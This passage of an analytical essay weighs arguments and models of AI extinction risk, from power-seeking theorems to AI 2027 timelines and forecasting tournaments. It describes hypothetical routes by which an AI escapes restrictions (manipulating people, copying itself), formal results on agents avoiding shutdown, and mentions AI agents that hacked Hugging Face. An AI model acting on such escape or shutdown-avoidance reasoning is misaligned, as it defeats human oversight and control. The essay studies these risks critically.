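Kovarik and his co-authors apply the test to an argument that almost any goal, pursued to the extreme by an AI with unlimited ability, would lead to human extinction. According to this argument, people can't specify exactly what they want, and an AI with a slightly wrong goal would have reasons to take the world apart for resources. People depend on that world to live, and a powerful enough AI could get round any restriction. The paper takes no position on whether the argument is correct. It lists what a model would need in order to bear on it:

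1. Its designers must have tried to describe the real situation. A mathematical model of chess is a good model of chess, but a poor one of a war between medieval kingdoms.
2. The things that people care about, such as being alive or happy, must not be basic labels in the model. If the AI simply chooses between buttons marked "help" and "harm", the model leaves out the difficulty of specifying what people want.
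3. The AI must be able to alter or dismantle almost anything. Most video games fail here because their scenery is inert.
4. Some outcomes must represent the extinction of humanity.
5. The AI must have at least one way round its restrictions. It might manipulate people or organisations that react to it, copy itself, break a restriction that is a physical part of its world, or discover something that its designers didn't know.

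To prove anything with the model, a team of outstanding experts would also have to find the AI's best strategy and show that it is the best. Experts can do this for simple games and some forms of poker, but not for the real world, which meets all five of the other conditions. Each condition makes the model more complicated, so Kovarik and colleagues suspect that a model meeting all five may be too complicated for anyone to solve. If so, the danger could be real even though current scientific methods can't detect it.

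The conditions are useful for judging existing models. In the trading model from the reply to Cowen, the AI has a choice, *k*, that kills everyone and gives it their goods. That is very close to an option explicitly labelled "harm", so the model can't help show whether an AI with an ordinary-looking goal would end up killing people.

The conclusion about unsolvable models is less secure, because the paper makes it plausible but doesn't prove it. The paper also suggests that researchers might split the problem into parts they can solve separately. Much of science also manages without such proofs. Nugent and colleagues, for example, simulated five million asteroids and counted the hits. A similar simulation for AI would need something to play the part of the extremely capable AI, and building it might create the danger that people wanted to study safely.

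If Kovarik and his co-authors are right, their argument is a more specific reason than the ground-sloth story to treat the absence of the paper Cowen asked for as only weak evidence against the danger.

### Theorems about power-seeking

Some researchers have tried to prove one part of the argument, that many different goals would lead AI systems to seek power. The best-known result is in Alexander Turner and colleagues' 2021 paper, *Optimal policies tend to seek power*. Thorstad restates the result in detail before criticising it.

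Turner's team imagines an agent moving between a finite number of situations, called states. Each state gives the agent a reward, and a reward one step later is worth only γ times as much, where γ is between 0 and 1. The power that an agent has in state *s* is

Power(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)].

Here *V*\* is the total reward the agent would collect if it acted perfectly from *s* onwards, and *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s*, which the agent can no longer affect. E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. The fraction at the front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. An agent therefore has more power in states from which it could collect more future reward, on average across those reward functions.

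The team proved that if the options available from one state include a copy of those available from another, the first state gives at least as much power for most reward functions. "Most" here means that, among all the ways of reassigning any given set of rewards to the states, at least as many give more power to the state with more options as give more power to the other. They also proved that, under certain conditions, moving towards more options tends to be the best choice.

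A small example shows why this matters for switching an AI off. Suppose a patient agent can either shut down for good or enter a room and then settle in one of two places, A or B. The rewards for shutdown, A and B are 1, 2 and 3 in some order. The highest reward is at A or B in four of the six possible orders, so the agent avoids shutdown in two-thirds of cases. If the room has 99 places to settle instead of two, it avoids shutdown in 99% of cases. The agent doesn't need any special wish to survive, because shutdown is one outcome among many and so is rarely the best.

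That is a contribution because it counters the view that only an AI with a built-in survival instinct would resist being switched off. But the model contains no people, so it fails Kovarik's requirement that some outcome represent human extinction. Turner's team went further only by conjecturing that far-sighted agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

Thorstad's main objection is that the argument for catastrophe needs a much stronger claim than the theorems establish, namely that many AI systems would pursue power so far that humanity permanently lost control. The theorems define power as being well placed to achieve one's goals, and even an agent that wanted to save the whales would seek that. Thorstad gives himself as an example. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares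 about other people, fairness and the law. It is also not obvious that keeping one's options open means getting rid of people. Thorstad cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who points out that disempowering humans might close off options by leaving fewer agents to interact with.

He also imagines designers replacing shutdown with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent does things like counting sheep and can never leave. If the room in the example has 99 places and Dreamland has 901, the agent's best outcome is in Dreamland in about 90% of cases. If the theorems are a good guide to behaviour, this gives designers an easy way to make AI safe. But nobody should rely on Dreamland for safety. A sensible agent would, it seems, see all the dreams as much the same. In that case, counting states is a poor guide to behaviour, and the original result about shutdown also loses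 much of its force.

His last objection is that real agents do not get their values by random reassignment. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he had an even chance of becoming one. Adding blackmail and murder as options creates many more reassignments that favour crime, without making him any more likely to commit a crime. Training also makes some values much more likely than others.

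*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, partly answers this. Thorstad lists its result among the theorems that build on Turner's. Krakovna and Kramar consider only goals consistent with the rewards an agent received in training, and prove that under certain assumptions the agent will still probably avoid shutdown in a new situation. This takes training into account, but they still have to assume how likely the agent is to learn each of these goals, which is much of what Thorstad disputes.

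Thorstad's own evidence about training is fairly weak. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine that it was superintelligent and that its only aim was to cure cancer quickly, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave good moral reasons. This is some evidence that language models understand instructions better than the simple systems in older examples. But a model that can explain why something is wrong may still do it. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face could probably have explained why the hack was wrong. So Thorstad shows that the theorems don't prove the dangerous step, but he doesn't show that the step is false.

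### How the AI 2027 timelines model works

The *AI 2027* scenario came with a different kind of model, used to forecast dates. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) tried to predict when a company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply. The forecast does not cover whether such an AI would be dangerous.

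Their simpler method uses time horizons measured by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In March 2025 the best public model could do 15-minute tasks 80% of the time. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated that this length was doubling every 4.5 months. They then had to choose the time horizon a superhuman coder would need on METR's scale. Lifland chose ten years of work and Jurkovic six weeks.

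They also had to decide whether the doublings would speed up. Lifland gave a 45% chance that the rate would stay the same, a 45% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before, and a 10% chance that the doublings would slow down. A computer drew values for all the uncertain quantities thousands of times and calculated an arrival date for each draw, allowing for AI systems speeding up AI research in the meantime. Lifland's median date was August 2027.

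Their preferred method was to estimate when AI would match the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, and then add the time needed to cross the remaining gaps between that test and real work. Some of the estimates for these gaps were little more than guesses. For the gap between working with constant feedback and working without it, Jurkovic estimated 3 months, while professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch estimated 18 months. Lifland's median forecast by this method was December 2028, and the FutureSearch forecasters' was 2032.

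The AI 2027 scenario was faster than most of its authors expected. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland defended its specificity, saying that vague statements are more likely to be true but that working a story out in detail produces definite hypotheses.

### What titotal found

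The pseudonymous blogger titotal, a computational physicist, spent his or her spare time going through the model's code, which was only about 300 lines long. Titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, objected most strongly to the curve in which each doubling takes 10% less time. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the next takes 4.05, the one after that 3.645, and so on. The total time for *n* doublings is

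4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)/0.1 months,

which can never exceed 45 months. The curve therefore reaches an infinite time horizon in under four years, wherever it starts. A Reddit user changed the starting point in the whole simulation from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the most likely arrival date was still in 2026, although the median moved to 2035.

There were other faults. Lifland and Jurkovic had fitted a curve to past RE-Bench scores, but the simulation used their own estimates of the date instead. (Titotal first called the write-up false on this point, but withdrew the word because one of its tables did give the estimates.) One of Lifland and Jurkovic's arguments for accelerating progress, about companies releasing models sooner after training them, actually supported the opposite conclusion. A graph that the *AI 2027* team had shared widely as its prediction did not come from the model.

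Lifland and Kokotajlo, who led the *AI 2027* project, paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding the mistakes. They agreed that the graph was unrepresentative, dropped the argument about release dates, and accepted that the RE-Bench step might be unnecessary. They conceded that their choice of accelerating curve was fairly arbitrary. But they still thought superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility, and maintained that no better model of AI timelines existed.

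Being the best available model is a weak defence, because such a model can still be too poor to rely on. Lifland's readers needed to know how much of the result came from data and how much from his intuition. He and Jurkovic later added a disclaimer that the forecast depended substantially on intuitive judgement.

In December 2025 they reported another mistake, in the calculation of how much AI would speed up research on the way to a superhuman coder. In their example, the speed of research should have been 1.87 times normal at the halfway point, but the code gave 3.06. The mistake had moved the model's median by about nine months. Titotal had noticed a sign of a problem when running the calculation backwards, which implied that AI progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022, although Jurkovic believed that AI tools had sped up progress on algorithms by only 3% to 30%.

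### How the forecasts moved

Lifland had already revised the model in May 2025, after suggestions from another critic. His two medians moved to February 2029 and March 2030, mostly because he changed how the model handled diminishing returns to research. The team released a rebuilt version that December. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model had, largely because it assumed less help from AI before that point. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* quoted Kokotajlo as saying his own forecast was now "around 2030".

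Events at first seemed to support the delay. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure later raised to about 75%. But by April 2026 Kokotajlo had moved his median for the automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) admitted that the time-horizon method had "huge weaknesses". Nobody knew what horizon amounted to full automation, or whether any finite horizon did, and people strongly disagreed about whether the trend would accelerate. Titotal had made much the same criticisms of the curve a year earlier. The team added two other methods, one based on how much AI speeds up software engineers and the other on AI companies' revenue.

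In November METR, which had seen internal data, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and thought AI was responsible for most of the increase. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as before, which put it five months ahead of the original scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their rebuilt model had given this less than a 4% chance.

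All of them now expect that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually every task before 2028. Simple extrapolations put the arrival of AI able to replace the best researchers between July 2027 and mid-2028. The team also ran its existing model and kept only the runs that matched METR's estimate, which gave a median of February 2027. This is a reasonable way to use new evidence, but the result depends on a small set of runs that were improbable under the model.

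In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi thought the team had moved in the right direction, though he put the chance of such an AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also complained that people should have changed their minds months earlier, given what the companies were already saying about their pace.

The original model's curve was still arbitrary and its code still had a bug, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the model was right after all. Titotal's critique showed that the model gave little support to an early date for AI's arrival, but that was not a reason, in 2025, to conclude that AI would arrive late.

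### Whether peer review would have helped

Cowen praised titotal's critique and took it as evidence that the team should have submitted its work to a journal. He has a point, since an editor would have chosen the referees independently and the team would have had to answer them before publication. Instead, almost a million people visited the website within weeks, and probably few of them read a long technical critique afterwards. Most readers couldn't check the code, and the pages of supporting research made the forecast look more solid than it was.

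But the team had asked for comments, and it reported that hundreds of people had reviewed the text, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, although some saw only parts of it. The faults remained. titotal, by contrast, read the code, derived the equation and drew the curves. A referee who did the same would have caught the infinite curve and the unused fit before publication, but many referees read only the paper. Even titotal missed the nine-month bug. So a journal might have helped, but publishing the code mattered more, because without it titotal could not have found most of these problems.

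Peer review would not have solved the main problem, which was that METR had measured only 11 models. But a good referee would have insisted that the authors state prominently which numbers they had guessed, as they eventually did.

### Checking a model

A reader who can't judge a model's details can still ask its authors to vary the inputs and see how much the answer changes. If reasonable people disagree about an input and the answer depends heavily on it, the model has not settled their disagreement. Lifland's ten-year requirement is more than 80 times Jurkovic's six weeks. The table shows how long after March 2025 each requirement would be reached in the simple version of their model, using their central estimates and leaving out costs and any help from AI. The last row is a deliberately extreme requirement.

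| Length of task required | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks of work | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years of work | 73 months | 37 months |
| 10,000 years of work | 118 months | 42 months |

Changing the requirement makes a difference in the middle column but hardly any in the right-hand one. The shape of the curve matters more than the disagreement between Lifland and Jurkovic, so it is also worth asking for the result with a different functional form (a different kind of equation relating the same quantities). Titotal fitted two accelerating curves to METR's data, each with three adjustable numbers. Both fitted almost equally well, but by 2030 one reached an infinite time horizon and the other a time horizon of only a few months. Titotal then drew six curves, each defensible with a plausible story, and the resulting forecasts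 for superhuman coders ranged from less than a year away to never.

Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that they couldn't test every part of the model against data without leaving out important factors. They had a point, since leaving a factor out means assuming it has no effect. A model of AI progress that ignores AI's help with research would have missed what METR found in November 2026. The sensible response is to include the factor and show the results with and without it, as Lifland did in his May 2025 revision.

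A model should also reproduce past data. If it can't, its authors need to explain why it should predict the future any better. Once titotal had included the model's assumed speed-ups, the central version of the accelerating curve did not match METR's earlier measurements at all. Matching past data is only a minimum, as titotal's two curves show, and some models have no past data to match. In 1975, nobody could have compared WASH-1400's total with a record of meltdowns, though engineers could compare its figures for pumps and valves with how those parts had performed.

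The most useful check is often to look for an assumption that almost determines the answer by itself. In the right-hand column of the table, that assumption is that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. With it, no requirement can push the date beyond 45 months. If each doubling took only 5% less time, reaching ten years of work would take 51 months instead of 37, and at 15% it would take 28. Lifland and Jurkovic originally used exactly 10% in every simulation, but the caption on their widely shared graph said 15%.

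When people use Turner's theorems to predict behaviour, the decisive assumption is that every reassignment of the rewards is equally likely. A critic who finds an assumption like this can accept all the mathematics and ask only why the assumption should be believed. The answer will usually be an informal argument.

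## Relying on the judgement of experts and forecasters

A reader who can't assess a model's main assumption may still know of someone whose judgement deserves trust, most obviously an expert on the subject or a forecaster who has often been right about other subjects. Narayanan and Kapoor think neither can supply a probability of extinction by AI that governments should use.

### The case against the numbers

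In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster trying to convince a sceptic that a risk has a certain probability. The forecaster can point to how often similar events have happened, derive the probability from a theory, or appeal to a record of good forecasts. They argue that none of these works for extinction by AI.

Those who reject frequencies do so because they see no informative reference class. *Forecasting AI Overview* mentions an attempt to build one from past catastrophes and extinctions, on the grounds that most expert forecasters start from such frequencies. This gives a forecaster a starting point, but no past catastrophe involved people losing control of a machine more capable than themselves.

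Several researchers have used theory to try to predict when human-level AI will arrive, assuming that it needs about as many computations as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor call this far more tenuous than the asteroid calculations, and point out that it has no bearing on whether people would lose control. They also argue that even a good model can't supply the probability that the model itself is wrong, so a forecaster who allows for that possibility has to guess how likely it is. This is true, but it applies equally to estimates of reactor and asteroid risk, so it can't be a reason to ignore AI estimates in particular.

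Forecasters who can't support an estimate with past frequencies or a theory can still appeal to their track record. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this for geopolitics, where forecasters have long records. But being excellent at predicting elections wouldn't make someone credible if they claimed, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI extinction is similarly unlike anything forecasters have shown they can predict. Extinction forecasts also take too long to check, and the event may be so rare that we can't use ordinary scores to tell a good estimate from a wild exaggeration.

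Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments using extinction probabilities to justify burdensome restrictions that they can't explain to the people affected. They are not against forecasting as such. AI as Normal Technology mentions in its new preface that Narayanan advises a large panel of experts who forecast AI progress, and that he considers the panel extremely valuable.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

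The Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is chief scientist, made the most thorough attempt to collect such estimates in a tournament that ran from June to October 2022. According to Williams, who helped write up some of the results, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts took part. The experts' fields included AI, nuclear weapons, climate and biology.

The organisers knew that the subject was a bad fit for a forecasting tournament. A few months earlier, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasters of existential risk get feedback slowly and have few good proxies for the outcomes that matter. It is also impossible to pay someone for correctly predicting extinction. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, participants could instead earn money by making arguments that persuaded others, by predicting smaller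 events on the way to disaster (such as a limited nuclear exchange), and by guessing what other participants would predict.

Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for predicting each other's answers. The idea is that if everyone else is trying hard to find the truth, the best way to predict their answers is to try hard as well. It performed as well as ordinary scoring in a test about the effects of Covid policies. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it works when there is little evidence to find, because extra effort may not bring anyone closer to the truth. Forecasters could instead give answers close to a well-known estimate, and the tournament has now published some.

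The organisers defined extinction as a fall in the human population to below 5,000. The AI experts' median estimate of extinction by AI before 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of their estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and only a quarter of them went above 1%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the people who were best at guessing others' views tended to give lower estimates of risk. Their skill at guessing could reflect good judgement, or just familiarity with the other forecasters.

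### Why so few people changed their minds

The two groups argued for months, with money on offer for persuading the other side, but the organisers reported that "few minds were changed". In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) say this would be puzzling if the participants had been weighing the evidence as probability theory requires, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms their views when nobody is likely to prove them wrong soon. They also found that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the next few years, and overestimated how worried others were.

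This explanation is plausible, but the same pattern could have an innocent cause. Someone may honestly believe that AI will become dangerous only once it is much more capable, and so expect nothing unusual for several years. Alexander noticed that the groups gave similar answers on questions with good past data, such as global warming and how often the World Health Organization would declare an emergency. Their answers differed on events that had never happened, such as bioengineered pandemics and AI catastrophes, where even careful people would have the most room to disagree.

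The discussions were also not very good. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was worried about AI, wrote that he had not noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning in the part of the tournament he saw. He thought the organisers had spread people too thinly over 59 questions. His main success was with someone who believed that nobody knew how an AI could ever understand causality. He referred them to the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on the subject. Some readers of Astral Codex Ten who had taken part also had complaints. One thought that the people worried about AI had only a superficial understanding of machine learning. Another said the organisers had wrongly counted him as a superforecaster, and that only about a third of his group had joined the discussion. A biology expert admitted to copying everyone else's answers on AI. These are a few people's recollections,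 but they are a reason not to treat the forecasts of 169 participants as 169 independent assessments.

The institute then tried again with fewer people and a narrower subject, asking people who were concerned about AI and people who were sceptical to look for the sources of their disagreement. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Neither group changed its view much. But when the question covered the next thousand years and a wider set of bad outcomes, including a major fall in population or very low well-being, the concerned group's median was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%. So the sceptics also thought AI could cause serious trouble, but mostly expected it to take much longer.

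Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, reached a compatible result by analysing interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast rather than bringing people together. They used several language models to extract the premises behind 209 conclusions about existential risk. Optimists and pessimists seldom disagreed about current facts. The AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for instance, agreed on what AI could do at the time and how bad extinction would be, but disagreed on how fast AI would improve and whether people could recover from failures. The method captures only what guests said on one podcast, which may not be what convinced them. Still, if the dispute is mainly about causes and the future, it makes sense that exchanging facts about the present settled so little of it.

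### How the short-term forecasts turned out

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcome. The first three rows cover tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension.

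| What AI achieved | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Dividing the experts' figure by the superforecasters' gives a likelihood ratio of between 2 and 4 for each row. The four rows are not independent, because anyone who underestimated language models in general would have got them all wrong. The overall ratio in favour of the experts' view of AI progress is therefore probably much closer to the ratio for a single row than to the roughly 65 to 1 produced by multiplying all four.

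Across all the subjects, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both were far better than a sample of educated members of the public, but neither beat a simple rule that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. They also greatly overestimated progress in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that anyone who gave any weight to the extinction estimates should prefer the superforecasters', because earlier research had found that trained forecasters beat subject experts. The tournament weakens that recommendation, because the superforecasters did not beat the experts overall and did worse than them on AI.

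The organisers had hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose long-term estimates to trust, but the correlations between participants' accuracy and their views on extinction risks were all close to zero. Because accuracy was measured on only 38 questions, few of them about AI, this is weak evidence that no connection exists. It does mean that nobody can yet cite the tournament to show that either the worried or the unworried are better forecasters.

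Later forecasts continued to run behind events. The institute now surveys a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, which is the panel that Narayanan advises. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance of AI solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem came within a year. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to reach 33% by the end of 2030. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed. (The set had only 15 problems, so this meant solving five.)

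Good forecasters respond to evidence about AI progress when they get it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares how panellists rated AI's importance by 2040, on a ten-point scale, in mid-2025 and in April and May 2026. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which closed about half the gap between them. But forecasters have had much less evidence about what very capable AI would do to people.

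### How scoring rules work

Comparing forecasters requires scoring each forecast against its outcome. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 70% forecast scores 0.3² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The same forecast scores ln 0.7 ≈ −0.36 if the event happens and ln 0.3 ≈ −1.20 if it doesn't, and scores closer to zero are better.

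Both rules reward honesty. Someone who believes 70% and reports 70% has an expected Brier score of 0.21. Reporting 90% instead would worsen it to 0.25.

The scoring rules differ most over rare events. If a forecaster gives an event no chance and it happens, the Brier score is 1, which is bad but possible to recover from. The log score is minus infinity, which no number of later successes can offset. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* reports that between five and eight superforecasters in the tournament entered exactly zero for various kinds of extinction.

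Narayanan and Kapoor think this penalty pushes estimates up, because a forecaster with only a vague idea of a risk is safer near the top of their range. But as they explain in a footnote, the incentive is to report the mean of the range. Suppose someone thinks the true probability is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million. The mean is about 0.5%, which looks high to anyone who thinks the smaller figure may well be right. Yet 0.5% is the correct figure for calculating the expected loss, so a government needs it to compare the risk with a threshold for action.

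### The forecaster who never goes below 1%

Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who both know the true probability of every event they forecast. F always reports it. G does too, unless it is below 1%, in which case G reports 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts with the log score, or about a trillion with the Brier score, before there was a 95% chance that F had the better score. They conclude that nobody could ever detect a forecaster who systematically exaggerates rare risks.

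The answer depends on F and G forecasting different events. Each one's score then depends heavily on luck, including whether they got easy questions, and this luck hides the tiny difference in skill. If they answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels out, because they give the same forecast, and get the same score, on the 99% of questions where the true probability is above 1%.

The effect can be worked out for the log score. Write *p* for the true probability and ε for G's minimum of 0.01. When *p* is below ε, F beats G by about ε − *p* if the event doesn't happen, and loses to G by ln(ε/*p*) if it does. F's expected advantage on that question is therefore about (ε − *p*) − *p* ln(ε/*p*). Averaged over all questions, including those where the two agree, this is

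∫₀^ε [(ε − *p*) − *p* ln(ε/*p*)] d*p* = ε²/2 − ε²/4 = ε²/4.

The variance of the gap comes almost entirely from the few unlikely events that happen, and is about

∫₀^ε *p* [ln(ε/*p*)]² d*p* = ε²/4.

So the mean and the variance are both about 0.000025 per question. After *n* questions, the expected gap is *n*ε²/4 and its standard deviation is the square root of the same quantity. For F to be ahead with 95% probability, the expected gap has to be about 1.645 standard deviations, which gives

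*n* ≈ 1.645² × 4/ε² ≈ 108,000.

When the forecasters answer different questions, the variance is about 0.5 instead of 0.000025, and *n* is about 2 billion. Narayanan and Kapoor's hundred million is an order-of-magnitude estimate that leaves out the constants. The table gives the results for both scores, and its last row covers questions chosen so that F and G always disagree.

| How F and G are compared | Log score | Brier score |
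|---|---|---|
| Different questions | 2 billion | 2 trillion |
| The same questions | 110,000 | 80,000 |
| The same questions, all with true probabilities below 1% | 1,100 | 800 |

The last row is approximate, because only about five of the events in a set of 1,000 such questions would happen. A tournament of that size would be large but possible.

Large exaggerations are easier to detect. In another of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples, one forecaster says 1% and another says one in a million. Suppose they give these probabilities to each of 300 independent dangers, and none of them happens. The first forecaster gave that result a probability of 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, and the second gave it more than 99.9%. The likelihood ratio is about 20 to 1 in favour of the second.

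Researchers could in principle detect exaggeration of rare risks by asking everyone the same questions, including enough about rare events, but few have tried. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute said in 2023 that forecasting of low probabilities was very little studied and that the institute was starting a project on it.

But this doesn't show that the extinction estimates are reliable. The thousand questions would have to be about events that can be checked within a few years, such as bank failures, dam collapses or unusual epidemics. A forecaster who did well on them would have shown an ability to tell 1% from 0.01% where records exist, but not an ability to predict what a superintelligent AI would do. So Narayanan and Kapoor's example of the election forecaster who predicts aliens is still a fair objection, even though their claim about a hundred million forecasts doesn't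 hold.

### Who becomes an expert or a forecaster

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the people who supply these numbers are unrepresentative. Someone who thinks AI can change the world is more likely to become an AI researcher, and someone who thinks it could end the world is more likely to work on AI safety, where colleagues will reinforce the belief. Forecasting as a hobby overlaps with effective altruism, a movement that takes existential risk seriously. In the tournament, 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. This may explain part of the difference between the groups, but it can't show which was right, because people who find an argument convincing tend to join the movement that makes it, whether or not the argument is sound.

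Other pressures work in the opposite direction. Superforecasters earn the title mostly on short-range questions about politics and economics, where it usually works to start from how often something has happened and adjust a little. This selects for people who distrust dramatic predictions. Scott Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, on Astral Codex Ten, calls AI an anomaly because that method has kept failing on it. In the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave only a 5% chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize problem that year. Some specialists told Alexander that these failures might be one long run of bad luck, because a forecaster who underestimates AI once will do so on every related question. Others thought that reasoning from general principles, which normally does worse, might work better for AI. The reluctance to seem alarmist that Caviola and colleagues found would also lower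 the estimates people give in public, whatever they privately believe.

Narayanan and Kapoor also mention reasons why estimates might be too low, but set them aside because they think those who want restrictions should have to justify their figures. A reader who wants the most accurate estimate has to consider both kinds of bias, regardless of who should bear the burden of proof in a debate. Nobody has measured either bias well enough to say which is larger.

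AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress too, although they now compete with the best humans. In September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a leading forecasting competition, for the first time, and Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites an analysis that put AI systems level with superforecasters. According to Harford, AI forecasters in a project involving Tetlock put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. The institute's staff told Alexander that asking an AI forecaster to assume fast progress doesn't help much, because it raises all its AI estimates without working out what the assumption implies.

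### A probability and the confidence behind it

Two people can give the same probability with very different amounts of support. Suppose one coin is known to be fair, and another has an unknown bias, with every possible bias equally likely. The chance of heads on the next toss is 50% for both. If each coin then lands heads five times in a row, the chance of heads on the next toss stays at 50% for the fair coin but rises to 6/7, or about 86%, for the other.

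The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and the economist Richard Zeckhauser separate probability from confidence. They judge confidence by how reliable the evidence is, how widely reasonable opinions vary, and how much new information could change the estimate. AI as Normal Technology cites their work and criticises AI extinction forecasts for poor evidence and a wide range of opinion. Both criticisms are fair. The wording of a question can also greatly change people's estimates when they have little information. When the tournament's organisers asked members of the public for odds instead of a percentage, the median estimate of extinction risk fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million. The organisers expected a smaller effect on experts and superforecasters, but did not know how much smaller.

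Someone who has to call the next toss should treat both coins alike, but confidence matters when there is time to learn more first. The panel's newest figures, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), are for a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of the world's population, a much lower bar than extinction. The median expert put the chance by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly until 2030 and 10% if it progresses rapidly. Much of the uncertainty is therefore about the pace of AI progress until 2030, which people will know within a few years. The 2% estimate still assumes that AI improves, and *A major flaw* (2025) argues that even the panel's "slow" scenario describes something close to human-level AI.

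Confidence also affects how far one should defer. Alexander put the chance of extinction at 33% when he read the tournament's results, and felt he should move towards the estimates of people with better credentials. After reading McCluskey's account of their arguments, he lowered his estimate only to 20–25%. He pointed out, not very seriously, that the experts and superforecasters had also refused to defer to each other. His halfway position is hard to justify arithmetically, but it is sensible to give a group's estimate less weight after learning that its members barely discussed the question.

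Another option is to average the groups' forecasts. On the tournament's short-term questions, the median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but averaging helps only when people make different mistakes. The type of average also matters when opinions are this far apart. The ordinary average of the 20% and 0.12% from the institute's later study is about 10%, while the geometric mean (the square root of their product) is about 1.5%. Someone who thinks one of the groups is right but has no idea which should use the 10%, because it gives the correct expected loss.

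In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, one of the tournament's organisers, said that both groups might be wrong, but that published figures give people a starting point for explaining their disagreements. People can also use the figures to see which decisions the disagreement affects. If a precaution is worth taking only when the risk is at least 0.4%, the AI experts' median of 3% is well above the threshold and the superforecasters' 0.38% is just below it. Someone who gave each figure an even chance of being right would put the risk at about 1.7% and take the precaution.

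## Asking for predictions that can be tested now

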